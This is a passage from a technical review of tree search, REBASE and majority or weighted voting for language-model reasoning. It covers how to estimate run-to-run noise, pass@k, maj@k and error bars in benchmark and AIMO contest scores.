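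The tree's four votes carry little more information than one. If the evaluator guesses, the correlation between any two of the tree's answers is 0.82, and the effective number of votes is 1.2. A perfect evaluator raises this only to 1.3. With a perfect evaluator, each of the tree's answers is right 67.5% of the time and their majority vote is right 75% of the time. Four independent answers of the same accuracy would win the vote 92% of the time.

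A better evaluator does not always make the result steadier. On a harder question, where the first step is right only 10% of the time, a majority vote over three complete solutions succeeds 10% of the time, with a variance of 0.088. The tree with a perfect evaluator succeeds 19% of the time, but its variance is 0.154 because its chance of success is closer to one half.

The example may also explain why Hugging Face's beam search did badly on easy problems. If most independent solutions are already right, the evaluator can't improve the result much, but replacing many separate beginnings with one can lead to a wrong answer if that beginning is flawed.

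### Independent subtrees

Hugging Face's remedy, diverse verifier tree search, divides the budget among separate subtrees. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, it grows four subtrees. In each, the program keeps only the highest-scoring step, and the model samples four continuations of it. The program never compares steps across subtrees, so an overrated step can displace others only in its own subtree. In Hugging Face's tests, this method did better than ordinary beam search with large budgets but worse with small ones.

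The table shows the effect of the separation when the example's budget is doubled to 12 half-steps. Both trees use six first steps and six continuations. The single tree keeps one of its six first steps and continues it six times. The divided tree has three subtrees, each of which generates two first steps, keeps one and continues it twice. In both cases, the result is decided by a vote over all six final answers.

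| Method | Right, if the evaluator guesses | Variance | Right, if the evaluator is perfect | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.015 |
| Three subtrees | 0.81 | 0.152 | 0.96 | 0.038 |

Six complete solutions with no evaluator would be right 86% of the time, with a variance of 0.121. Separate subtrees are slightly less accurate when the evaluator is perfect, but they avoid most of the loss in accuracy when it is useless.

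### REBASE and weighted votes

REBASE, short for reward balanced search, also avoids betting everything on the top step. It was introduced by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*. The method begins with as many first steps as the number of solutions it needs. At each depth, a process reward model gives each partial solution j a reward $R_j$, and the program sets its number of continuations to

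$$W_j=\text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right),$$

where B is the number of solutions still unfinished and $T_b$ controls how evenly the program divides the budget. Suppose four first steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. With $T_b$ at 0.2, they get three, one, zero and zero continuations. With $T_b$ at 1, each gets one, and nothing is pruned.

The exponential formula resembles the one in particle filtering, but REBASE rounds each partial solution's share of the budget to a whole number of continuations instead of sampling at random. If all the scores are equal, every partial solution gets exactly one continuation and the method becomes ordinary sampling. An evaluator whose scores don't reflect the quality of the steps therefore does no harm if those scores are similar, but if they differ widely, it concentrates the budget on a few arbitrary partial solutions.

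A weighted vote over the finished solutions, which are the leaves of the tree, then decides the answer. Each solution's vote is proportional to its score from the reward model. If two solutions end in 72 with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and three end in 68 with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then 72 wins by 1.7 to 1.0, although more solutions end in 68.

Members of the same group took second place in the first AIMO contest using weighted voting without tree search, because the contest's computing limits were too tight for it. *CMU-MATH team's innovative approach secures 2nd place at the AIMO prize* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a plain vote over 32 samples solved two of the ten public practice problems. On two others, the model found the right answer but wrong answers outvoted it. Weighted voting solved four of the ten.

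On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma scored 46.8% using REBASE with 32 solutions and 45.5% using a weighted vote over 256 independent samples. The difference is small for 500 questions, but REBASE used only about a seventh of the computation. REBASE did better than independent sampling on the harder problems and about as well on the easiest two of the five difficulty levels. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every compute budget. Wu and colleagues note that it uses much of its computation on exploration and often leaves solutions unfinished, so there are fewer answers to include in the vote.

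Later work also combined search and voting. *s1* (2025) found that REBASE with a majority vote over 16 solutions improved a reasoning model more than majority voting alone. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) scores blocks of text instead of single steps and ends with a weighted vote. With 64 solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 45.7% on four mathematics competitions, and the method needed much less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy.

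Wu and colleagues suggest that REBASE works like sampling from a better model. This may describe the quality of its individual solutions, but solutions that share a beginning are not independent, as samples from a better model would be. Weighting the votes doesn't make them independent. The same reward model's scores determine which beginnings get more continuations and how much each finished solution counts, so if its scores are too high for a wrong first step, that step can lead to more votes, each with more weight.

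## Does tree search give steadier scores when it is rerun?

Tree search can make a score more or less repeatable, depending on the evaluator and the difficulty of the questions. The direct test is to run tree search and majority voting many times each on the same questions and compare the spread of their scores. Most evidence of this kind comes from *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026).

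### Ten strategies, 30 runs each

The revised paper compares ten ways of getting an answer from one small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers ran each strategy 30 times on each of six tasks:

- 100 Game of 24 puzzles
- 109 university science problems from SciBench
- 100 HumanEval programming problems
- 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents
- 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge
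- 50 requests for a Shakespearean sonnet that includes three given words

They did not fix random seeds, because most providers don't offer that option, so the spread is what an ordinary user would see. The temperature was 1.0 for the sonnets and 0.7 for everything else.

Three of the strategies are simple: a direct answer, a single chain of thought (the model reasons in writing before it answers) and a majority vote over several chains. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, such as looking up a document, and Reflexion has the model criticise its earlier attempts and try again. The other five strategies, which use search, are the breadth-first and depth-first versions of Tree of Thoughts, RAP, Fleet of Agents, and Graph of Thoughts, which can also merge partial solutions.

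The table lists the strategies from lowest to highest Run Noise, the paper's measure of how much a strategy's score varies between runs.

| Strategy | Average score | Run Noise | Cost (vote = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet of Agents | 45.5% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 41.5% | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 9.5% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 33.6% | 1.9 | 7.1 |
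| RAP | 37.1% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Single chain of thought | 27.9% | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Direct answer | 13.4% | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| ReAct | 30.4% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Reflexion | 31.2% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Majority vote | 22.7% | 8.1 | 1 |

By this measure, all five searches are steadier than every other strategy, and majority voting is by far the noisiest. The table contradicts the paper's text, which says that search amplifies Run Noise.

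The strategy with the highest average score on a task can still score lower than another in a single run. On HotpotQA, ReAct had the highest average and Fleet of Agents was its nearest rival, but ReAct scored higher in only 77% of the paired runs. If both scores are roughly normal and equally spread, ReAct's true average is higher by about one standard deviation of a single run, and its average over five runs would be higher than Fleet of Agents' five-run average about 95% of the time on these 100 questions.

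### A noise measure that does not add up

The six tasks have very different score ranges, so Potamitis and colleagues convert each run's score to a z-score. They subtract the task's average over all strategies and runs, then divide by the standard deviation of those scores. To get a strategy's Run Noise, they compute the variance of its z-scores on each task and average over the tasks. For example, if all the scores on a task have a standard deviation of 20 points and one strategy's scores have a standard deviation of 4, that strategy's z-scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04.

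The values in the table cannot come from this definition. Pooled across strategies, the z-scores on a task have a variance of 1, which includes the differences between strategies and the variation between runs. So if each strategy was run the same number of times, the average Run Noise of the ten strategies can't be above 1, but the lowest value in the table is 1.2.

The values for a second measure, Global Noise, fail a similar check. Global Noise is the variance of a strategy's z-scores pooled across all tasks, so it includes both the variation between runs and the strategy's unevenness across tasks. It should be at least about as large as Run Noise, but it is smaller for all ten strategies. The appendix also gives the gap between the highest and lowest Run Noise as 0.038, but in the main table it is 6.9.

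The paper's own confidence intervals are evidence against its ranking of the strategies by Run Noise, which would still be useful if the units were the only problem. In the appendix, the researchers support this ranking with a rank correlation of 0.90 between Run Noise and the ordinary standard deviation of the scores on each task. But they calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the runs, so a strategy whose scores vary more should get a wider interval.

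The next table compares Run Noise with those intervals for four strategies. The widths and margins are in percentage points. The last two columns come from the paper's first version, which used ten runs per task.

| Strategy | Run Noise | Interval width, original prompts | Interval width, improved prompts | First version, original prompts | First version, improved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
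| Majority vote | 8.1 | 3 | 5 | ±1.2 | ±1.1 |
| Fleet of Agents | 1.2 | 5 | 6 | ±1.4 | ±1.3 |
| Single chain of thought | 2.7 | 5 | 8 | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 1.4 | 6 | 7 | ±2.1 | ±1.8 |

Majority voting has the highest Run Noise but the narrowest interval in all four comparisons. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts has low Run Noise but wide intervals, and the first version of the paper classed it as unstable.

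Different weights for the tasks could explain part of the conflict, but not the values that the definition rules out. On Game of 24, the strategies' scores have a standard deviation of only 7 points, so a strategy with a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points would get a variance of 0.33 there, eight times as much as in the example above. A strategy that is noisy on that one task could therefore have high Run Noise but a steady average in points.

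*ReasonBENCH* therefore doesn't settle whether search or voting is steadier. Fleet of Agents scored higher than breadth-first Tree of Thoughts and looks a little steadier in every column, but the difference in Run Noise is small enough to be chance, even with 180 runs of each. Three of the *ReasonBENCH* researchers, including Potamitis, also helped design Fleet of Agents.

The standard deviation in points for each strategy and task would resolve the conflict. The appendix reports that nine combinations of strategy and task had a standard deviation of at least 4 points, and that 24 were significantly above 2.1 points, but it doesn't list which ones. These values are large, because if answers are independent, the standard deviation can be at most 5 points on 100 questions and 7.1 on 50. The project's code repository, au-clan's *ReasonBENCH*, lists code, datasets and settings, but no run-by-run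 scores.

### The strategies did not compete on equal terms

The comparison would be unfair even with a sound measure of noise, because the searches used much more computation than the vote. The vote cost about five times as much as a single chain, which suggests it used about five chains per question. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts cost six times as much as the vote. For the same money, the vote could have used about 30 chains, which would have made it steadier on most questions where answers can be compared.

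The limits on response length probably favoured tree search too. GPT-4.1 Nano could write at most 200 or 300 tokens per reply on five of the tasks, and 800 for a sonnet. A chain of thought, whether used alone or in a vote, has to fit its reasoning and final answer into one reply. Tree search usually spreads its reasoning over many replies, one step in each, so the total can be much longer. Current reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens per answer, so results under these limits may not apply to them.

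On HotpotQA, the multi-step strategies could also look up documents. The paper doesn't mention lookup for direct answers, single chains or votes. Without it, those methods would have to rely on what the model learned in training.

Several of the tasks are also unsuited to voting, which counts matching answers. Good sonnets and correct programs, like solutions to the Game of 24, are rarely identical. This may partly explain why voting scored 22.7%, below the 27.9% of a single chain.

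Formatting was probably another reason. When the researchers clarified the prompts and improved the software that finds answers in the responses, the score rose to 41.0% for the vote and 39.8% for the single chain. The scores in the main table match the results with the original prompts, so the Run Noise of 8.1 seems to have been measured on a voting system that often lost points over formatting.

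Formatting also explains much of the result for depth-first Tree of Thoughts, which has fairly low Run Noise but got more than 90% of its answers wrong. It scored at or near zero on HumanEval, HotpotQA and SciBench, while other strategies using the same model scored between 5% and 47%. Potamitis and colleagues attribute these low scores to wrongly formatted answers. A strategy that scores zero in every run has no variation on that task, so a formatting fault can make it look steady.

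The searches may not have performed as well as they could have, either. In the repository's settings for Game of 24, breadth-first Tree of Thoughts keeps three partial solutions at each level, while Yao and colleagues kept five.

### What changed the spread

The researchers also changed one part of the set-up at a time to see what affects the variation between runs. These experiments are easier to interpret than the ranking, because each one compares a strategy with itself.

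They first varied the temperature, running Fleet of Agents, ReAct and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts at 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on Game of 24, SciBench and the sonnets. Two of the nine combinations of method and task showed no variation, because Fleet of Agents got every sonnet right and ReAct got every sonnet wrong. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores spanned a range about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes wider.

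These systems' scores still vary between runs at temperature zero, where tokens are no longer drawn at random. Potamitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling is not the main cause of the variation, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it doesn't measure how much sampling contributes at a temperature of 0.7. Other sources of variation remain at temperature zero. Rounding differences can affect a long search at many points, and Fleet of Agents also copies agents at random, whatever the temperature.

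Better prompts and answer extraction raised the average score of all ten strategies, by 4 points for RAP and up to 21 for direct answers. The first version of the paper said these changes also reduced the variation between runs. The revised version says they did not, and its intervals support this, since they widened for eight of the ten strategies, though for some by only a point. This may be partly because the scores moved closer to 50%, where there is more room for random variation. Direct answers, for example, went from 10.6% to 31.3%, and their interval widened from 2 points to 6.

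A better evaluator made search steadier in Game of 24. A program can check whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, so the researchers used that check in place of the model's judgement of each partial solution. With the rest of the search unchanged, this raised the average score and narrowed the spread for all three search strategies they tested.

This fits the earlier two-step example. In the harder version of that example, however, a perfect evaluator increased the variance, so the effect could differ on other tasks. Few tasks have a perfect evaluator, so the experiment is most useful as evidence that the evaluator's mistakes cause a good part of the noise in these searches.

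The researchers also compared three pairs of smaller and larger OpenAI models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, using the same strategies and prompts. In each pair, the larger model had a higher average score and a narrower spread.

### Variation in single answers and in whole runs

The researchers also analysed the variance of individual answers, each marked right or wrong. Of this variance, 24.8% remained unexplained. The rest came mostly from the difficulty of the questions and how well each strategy suited each task and question. The amount of text the model wrote accounted for 5.7% of the total, and differences between whole runs for 1.2%.

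The unexplained quarter, which Potamitis and colleagues present as a major finding, includes the run noise on each question, p(1−p), so some remainder is unavoidable. Most of that noise cancels out in the score for a whole benchmark.

The 1.2% is the share of the variance that moves a whole run's score up or down. Tasks have about 85 questions on average, so if answers were independent, about 1/85 of the variation within questions would appear as differences between runs, or about 0.4% of the total variance. The reported share is three times as large, so something may have affected many answers in the same run, such as a slow or faulty service. If so, the usual formula for independent answers would understate how much scores varied between runs.

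The cost of a search also varies between runs, and more expensive runs often score lower. For breadth-first Tree of Thoughts on the sonnets, the correlation between a run's cost and its score was −0.91 over the 30 runs. For RAP on HumanEval, it was −0.90. One likely reason is that a search can stop when it finds a good answer but otherwise continues and adds to the cost. A fixed spending limit could therefore cut off the runs that are already going badly.

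### Search and voting with the same computation

A fair test would give tree search and majority voting the same amount of computation and rerun both many times. Such tests are scarce. Recent papers often match, or at least report, the computation but give only one score per method.

Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N, weighted best-of-N, and beam search with separate subtrees, all with the same budget. They did not compare it with a plain majority vote, and their main results include no repeated seeds or standard deviations. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, particle filtering beat the subtree search by one problem for three of the four models and by two for the other. Any one of these leads could easily disappear in a second run.

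Some of the gaps on MATH500 are probably too large to be due to chance. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, particle filtering scored 74.4% and the subtree search 65.7%, a gap of 8.7 points. If answers to different questions are independent, the difference between two single runs on 500 questions has a standard deviation of at most 3.2 points. But Puri and colleagues also describe a variant that scored 87.2% as beating OpenAI's o1, while their table gives 87.0% for o1-preview, a difference of one question.

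*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) compares search with both plain and weighted voting. The table shows accuracy, with the amount of computation in the paper's own units in brackets:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.3% (0.83) | 34.0% (2.44) |
| Weighted vote | 81.7% (0.83) | 37.2% (2.44) |
| Tree search | 81.8% (0.55) | 37.2% (2.68) |
| Beam search | 82.8% (1.55) | 37.8% (6.50) |

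Tree search and weighted voting were equally accurate on MATH and used almost the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the easier test, their scores differed by about one question out of 1,319, but tree search used a third less computation. Both methods use a trained model to score solutions, and both were more accurate than a plain vote, so most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the scoring model rather than the tree. The comparison doesn't include the spread between runs, so it can't show which method is steadier.

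More recent work also leaves out variation between runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) tests beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, each followed by a majority vote, and reports accuracy, tokens and time. Its new method prunes some solutions and moves the budget elsewhere, so the number of solutions in the final vote can also change. Even with repeated runs, it would be hard to tell whether a change in steadiness came from the search or from the size of the vote. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* proposes a standard for reporting a search's computation and time, but the standard doesn't include variation between runs.

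*Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report repeated trials, though its method is not a tree search. The model writes a pool of solutions, then reads the pool, looks for where the solutions disagree and writes a new answer. The researchers repeated this review 25 times per problem. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2024, the share of correct answers rose from 74.3% for ordinary samples to 88.1% for reviewed ones. The share of problems answered correctly in more than half of the trials rose from 76.7% to 90.0%. Sampling with review took 50 calls to the model, compared with 25 for sampling alone.

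However, the 25 reviews of a problem all used the same pool of solutions. Rerunning the whole system would produce a new pool, which might contain different mistakes, so these trials leave out part of the run-to-run variation. Similarly, a tree search experiment that kept one finished tree and repeated only the last step would miss how the surviving branches vary between runs.

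## How should the score of a voting or searching system be estimated and reported?

How to estimate a score depends on whether it should describe the model or a system built around it. To estimate a model's pass@1, an evaluator can draw several answers per question and report their average accuracy (avg@k), because each answer to a question is a separate sample with the same chance of being correct. To score a system that votes or searches, the evaluator has to rerun the whole system. If a system takes 64 votes on each of 50 questions, the model writes 3,200 solutions, but they give only one observation of maj@64 per question.

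A rerun has to repeat everything that chance can affect. For tree search, this means building a new tree each time. If the system has a time limit, each rerun needs the same limit and the same hardware. Plain majority voting is easier to study, since its votes are independent draws and an evaluator can reuse a stored pool of answers.

### Estimating pass@k and maj@k from a pool

The pass@k estimator of Chen and colleagues is the share of all possible groups of k answers from the pool that contain at least one right answer. The same idea works for maj@k. The evaluator takes a vote within each group of k and averages the results. In the earlier example, eight answers ended in 72, 72, 72, 68, 68, 70, 80 and 144, and 72 was correct. These answers form 56 groups of three:

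| Right answers in the group | Groups | Result of the vote | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 16 | 72 wins | 16 |
| One, with two different wrong answers | 27 | Three-way tie | 9 |
| One, with 68 twice | 3 | 68 wins | 0 |
| None | 10 | A wrong answer wins | 0 |

The estimate of maj@3 is therefore 25/56, or 45%, and the estimate of pass@3 is 46/56, or 82%. With k = 8 there is only one group, so each estimate is either 0 or 1, except that maj@8 can be a fraction if the vote is tied.

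A larger pool has too many groups to list, so a program usually draws a thousand or so at random. These groups overlap, so they are not independent runs, and dividing by the square root of the number of groups gives a standard error that is too small. For example, take a question with two possible answers at even odds, a pool of 60 answers and votes of 15. The pool contains more than 50 trillion groups of 15, but any two share almost four answers on average. Averaging over all the groups estimates maj@15 about as precisely as six independent votes would. Overlapping groups are still a good way to estimate the average, because splitting the pool into separate groups would give only four independent votes.

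The spread between overlapping groups also understates the run-to-run noise, because every group comes from the same pool. For the question at even odds, the variance between groups is about a sixth too low with 60 answers in the pool and about a third too low with 30. With 15 answers, every group is the same and the variance is zero. Separate groups avoid this problem because no two of them share an answer.

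### Measuring the run noise

With R complete runs of any system, let $\hat p_i$ be the share of runs in which it got question i right. Zhou and colleagues estimate the average run variance of a question as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

The factor R/(R−1) is needed because a few results lie closer to their own average than to the true chance. Dividing the estimate by N gives the variance of a single run's score, and dividing it by NR gives the variance of the average score over all R runs.

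If two runs disagree on $d$ of $N$ questions, the standard deviation of one run's score is about $\sqrt{d/2}/N$. For example, if two runs of a voting system disagree on 12 of 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points for a single run and 1.7 points for the average of the two.

The two total scores contain much less information than the question-level results. If the second run gains six questions and loses six others, the totals are equal and the estimated noise is zero. Even with five totals, the true standard deviation could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. This is why question-level estimates were so much more accurate in Wang's simulation.

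Run totals are still useful for detecting problems that affect many questions in the same run, which the question-level estimate misses. If a slow server lowers the scores on many questions in one run, for example, the totals will vary more between runs than the formula predicts. An evaluator who has both can compare them, and a large gap is a reason to look for a shared cause.

### Pass@k can be noisier than pass@1

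Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to criticise each step of its own reasoning. Their main results use eight answers per problem. To find out how far those results might drift, they took 128 answers to each problem in two small benchmarks and divided them into 16 separate sets of eight. The standard deviations below are between sets, in percentage points:

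| Benchmark | Problems | Pass@1, estimated by avg@8 | Standard deviation | Pass@8 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 27.7% | 2.0 | 56.5% | 5.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 83 | 62.3% | 0.9 | 83.7% | 1.8 |

Pass@1 and pass@8 were computed from the same answers, yet pass@8 varied two to three times as much. Each set of eight answers gives eight observations of pass@1 for a problem but only one of pass@8. On AIME, pass@1 averaged over eight answers had a standard deviation of 2.0, which implies about 5.7 for a run with one answer per problem. Pass@8 was therefore about as noisy as a single-answer run, although it took eight times as many answers.

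Noise of this size affects the comparisons in the paper's main table. The model's pass@8 score on AIME was 63.3% with its critiques switched off and 56.7% with them on, a difference of two problems. If both modes are equally noisy, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of almost 8 points, so Xu and colleagues are right to call the modes comparable.

Whether pass@8 is noisier than the alternatives depends on the chance p that one answer is right. The next table gives the variance that one question contributes when the model answers it once, and when an evaluator uses eight answers in each of the two ways:

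| Chance p | Expected pass@8 | One answer | Average of eight | Pass@8 from eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.223 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.245 |
| 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.210 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.004 |

Pass@8 varies very little between runs on questions that the model solves half the time, since eight failures in a row are rare. On questions that the model solves less than about 19% of the time, pass@8 varies more than the score of a single answer. AIME is hard for a small model, so many of its questions are probably in that range.

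Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, recommend pass@k for the opposite reason, as a low-variance way to follow a model during training. They tested saved versions of a model from different points in its training. Their measure of stability, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if every later version scores higher than every earlier one and close to 0 if the order looks random. With 16 answers per question, it rose when they replaced pass@1 with pass@16:

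| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MATH | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In another test with three models and the same four benchmarks, pass@16 raised the correlation in eight of twelve cases. It also better predicted how twelve small models would rank after the same fine-tuning. Half of all model pairs changed order relative to their earlier greedy scores, but only 23% did relative to their earlier pass@16 scores.

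These results concern how well a score tracks training, while *Stepwise Think-Critique* measured how much a score changes when the same model answers again, so both findings can be true. Pass@16 hardly changes on questions that a model already solves half the time, so small fluctuations between checkpoints have little effect there. It changes most on questions the model has only begun to solve, where the effect of training may be clearer.

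The claim of low variance is weaker. *MaP* approximates the variance of pass@k from n answers as

$$\frac{k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}\,p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The average of the same n answers has variance p(1−p)/n, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. The variance of the pass@k estimate is approximately this value multiplied by $k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}$, a factor that is below 1 on easy questions but above 1 on hard ones. For k = 8, it exceeds 1 whenever p is below 26%. The approximation requires n to be much larger than k, but the experiments computed pass@16 from exactly 16 answers.

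Wang and colleagues keep ordinary scoring for multiple-choice tests, because repeated guessing inflates pass@k. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts.

### Choosing the number of runs

More runs per question leave less money for questions. Suppose a new question costs $c_q$ to write and check, and one run on it costs $c_r$. With N questions and R runs, the total cost is $N(c_q+Rc_r)$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is then proportional to

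$$\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\mu}{R}\right)(c_q+Rc_r),$$

where σ² is the variance between questions and μ is the average run variance of a question. Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on R. One, $R\sigma^2c_r$, grows with R and the other, $\mu c_q/R$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule of Zhou and colleagues:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu\,c_q}{\sigma^2\,c_r}}.$$

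GPT-4.1 had a run variance of 0.055 and a question variance of 0.188 on their programming problems. Suppose a new problem costs $10, a run on it costs 20 cents and the budget is $1,000. The best number of runs is $\sqrt{0.055\times10/(0.188\times0.2)}$, or 3.8. The table compares this with other choices:

| Runs per problem | Problems the budget allows | Standard deviation of the score, in points |
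|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 92 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 71 | 5.2 |

One to twenty runs per problem give nearly the same precision here, so rough cost estimates are good enough. Using their typical variances, Zhou and colleagues find that five runs per problem are best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If problems are ten times more expensive than that, five runs make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best number of runs would. If they are ten times cheaper, the interval is 9% wider. When new problems cost nothing, it is always best to run as many problems as possible once each.

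For a voting system, $c_r$ covers all the votes in a run. Taking eight votes instead of one multiplies $c_r$ by eight, which divides the best number of runs by 2.8 before accounting for any change in the noise. In the example, that number falls from 3.8 to between one and two.

A paired comparison usually needs many more runs, because most of the question noise cancels. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the run noise had about six times the standard deviation of the question noise, and so about 36 times the variance. If a new problem costs $10 and each model's run costs 20 cents, the rule gives about 30 runs per model.

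The rule also assumes that the evaluator wants to predict performance on new questions and can get more of them. If only the existing questions matter, the evaluator can add runs until the run noise is small enough. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, chose ten runs by watching the confidence interval narrow as they added runs. Their benchmark has 1,460 questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the final 95% interval was about 1.1 points wide.

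That width reflects only run-to-run noise. If the aim is to predict performance on similar questions, a score near 30% from a single run on 1,460 independent questions has an interval 4.7 points wide, and more runs can narrow it only partly. The true interval would be wider because the benchmark presents each exam question in both English and Hindi, and the two versions are not independent.

### Error bars on small benchmarks

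The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, can give impossible results on a small benchmark. This is partly why Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves 29 of 30 problems, the interval runs from 90% to 103%. If it solves all 30, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model would be certain to score 100% on another set of problems.

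The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for a share of successes, gives 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30 and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30. It suits one run on independent questions, including one run of a voting system, but not pooled results from several runs, since the runs share the same questions. For repeated runs, Zhou and colleagues recommend a bootstrap that redraws whole questions. However, a bootstrap gives a perfect score an interval of zero width, because every redrawn set is also perfect.

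An interval for the run noise needs similar care if it comes from a few total scores, because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The multiplier should be 4.3 instead of 1.96 with three totals, and 2.8 with five.

Reports also need to state what a figure after a ± sign means. The pass@8 score of 56.5% on AIME 2024 could come with any of these, in percentage points:

| What the figure describes | Standard deviation |
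|---|---|
| One evaluation with eight answers per problem | 5.5 |
| The average of all 16 evaluations, on these 30 problems | 1.4 |
| The same average, as a measure of performance on similar problems | 7.3 |

Xu and colleagues report the first and say so. The last is the largest, even with 128 answers per problem, because there are only 30 problems. It follows from their figures and the binomial variance.

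### The best of many runs

A team that runs a system many times and reports its best score will usually overstate the system's ability. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 21 runs is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Nitarach reports a mean of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7 for the third AIMO contest, so the best of 21 runs should be about 42.5 by chance alone. The actual best was 42. The expected score of a new run is still 39.3.

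Nitarach estimates a 5.6% chance that a run scores 42 or more. This estimate treats the score as continuous, but scores are whole numbers, so a fairer cut-off is 41.5, which gives 9.8%. Nitarach compares each submission to a lottery ticket and recommends submitting the unchanged program repeatedly.

The same effect makes it risky to choose the best of several variants. Nitarach tried 13 changes to the prompts, temperature or number of attempts with gpt-oss-120b. If none had made a difference, the highest first score would still have been expected to reach about 42. The highest was 41, for the prompt that did worse when Nitarach repeated it. The 13 first scores averaged 38.2, about one problem below the unchanged system, so the changes may have done slight harm.

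Comparing a best score with an average is also a mistake. Nitarach says that the best voted score, 42, is six problems below the average number of problems the model solves at least once in 20 attempts, which is 45.5. The difference between those two numbers is 3.5. The average voted score is 6.2 below 45.5, and that is the fair comparison because both are averages.

The simplest protection is to choose a system on one set of runs and report its score from new ones. A report that gives a best score should also give the number of runs and their average score.

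### Why a contest can reward noise

Noise can be an advantage in a contest that ranks entries by a single score. Nakago argues that this happened in the third AIMO contest, where the best-scoring public program's scores varied widely and the final ranking changed a lot. Only the top places won prizes, so competitors did better by aiming for a high best-case score than for a high average.

Time management was one way to raise that upper end. In the luckiest case Nakago describes, a program settles easy problems after a few samples, spends longer on medium ones and gives hard ones only a short time, relying on the first few answers being right. This approach lowers the average score but widens the spread. In Nakago's illustration with 200 high-variance entries, four solve 45 problems, and an entry with a higher average but less variance has almost no chance of winning.

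A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 200 careful entries each average 41 problems with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 200 risky ones average 39 with a standard deviation of 3. A careful entry beats a risky one more than two thirds of the time. But the table gives the expected score of the best entry in each group, treating scores as normal and entries as independent:

| Basis of the ranking | Best careful entry | Best risky entry |
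|---|---|---|
| One run | 45.1 | 47.2 |
| Average of five runs | 42.8 | 42.7 |

If each entry is run only once, a risky entry will usually win. Averaging five runs removes that advantage, and averaging more would favour careful entries. But each run in this contest could take five hours, so organisers might rerun only the leading entries.

No entry in the contest reached the 47 problems required for the $1.5 million prize, according to Nakago. Nitarach lists 46 as the top leaderboard score in April 2026. A program with Nitarach's average and spread would score 46 or more about once in 7,500 runs, so the program that scored 46 probably had a higher average, a much wider spread or both.

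Nakago suggests showing programs all the problems at the start and letting them submit several answers with a confidence for each. A program that gave two answers similar confidence could then earn partial credit instead of gaining or losing the whole point. Nakago acknowledges that such scoring would be harder to understand.
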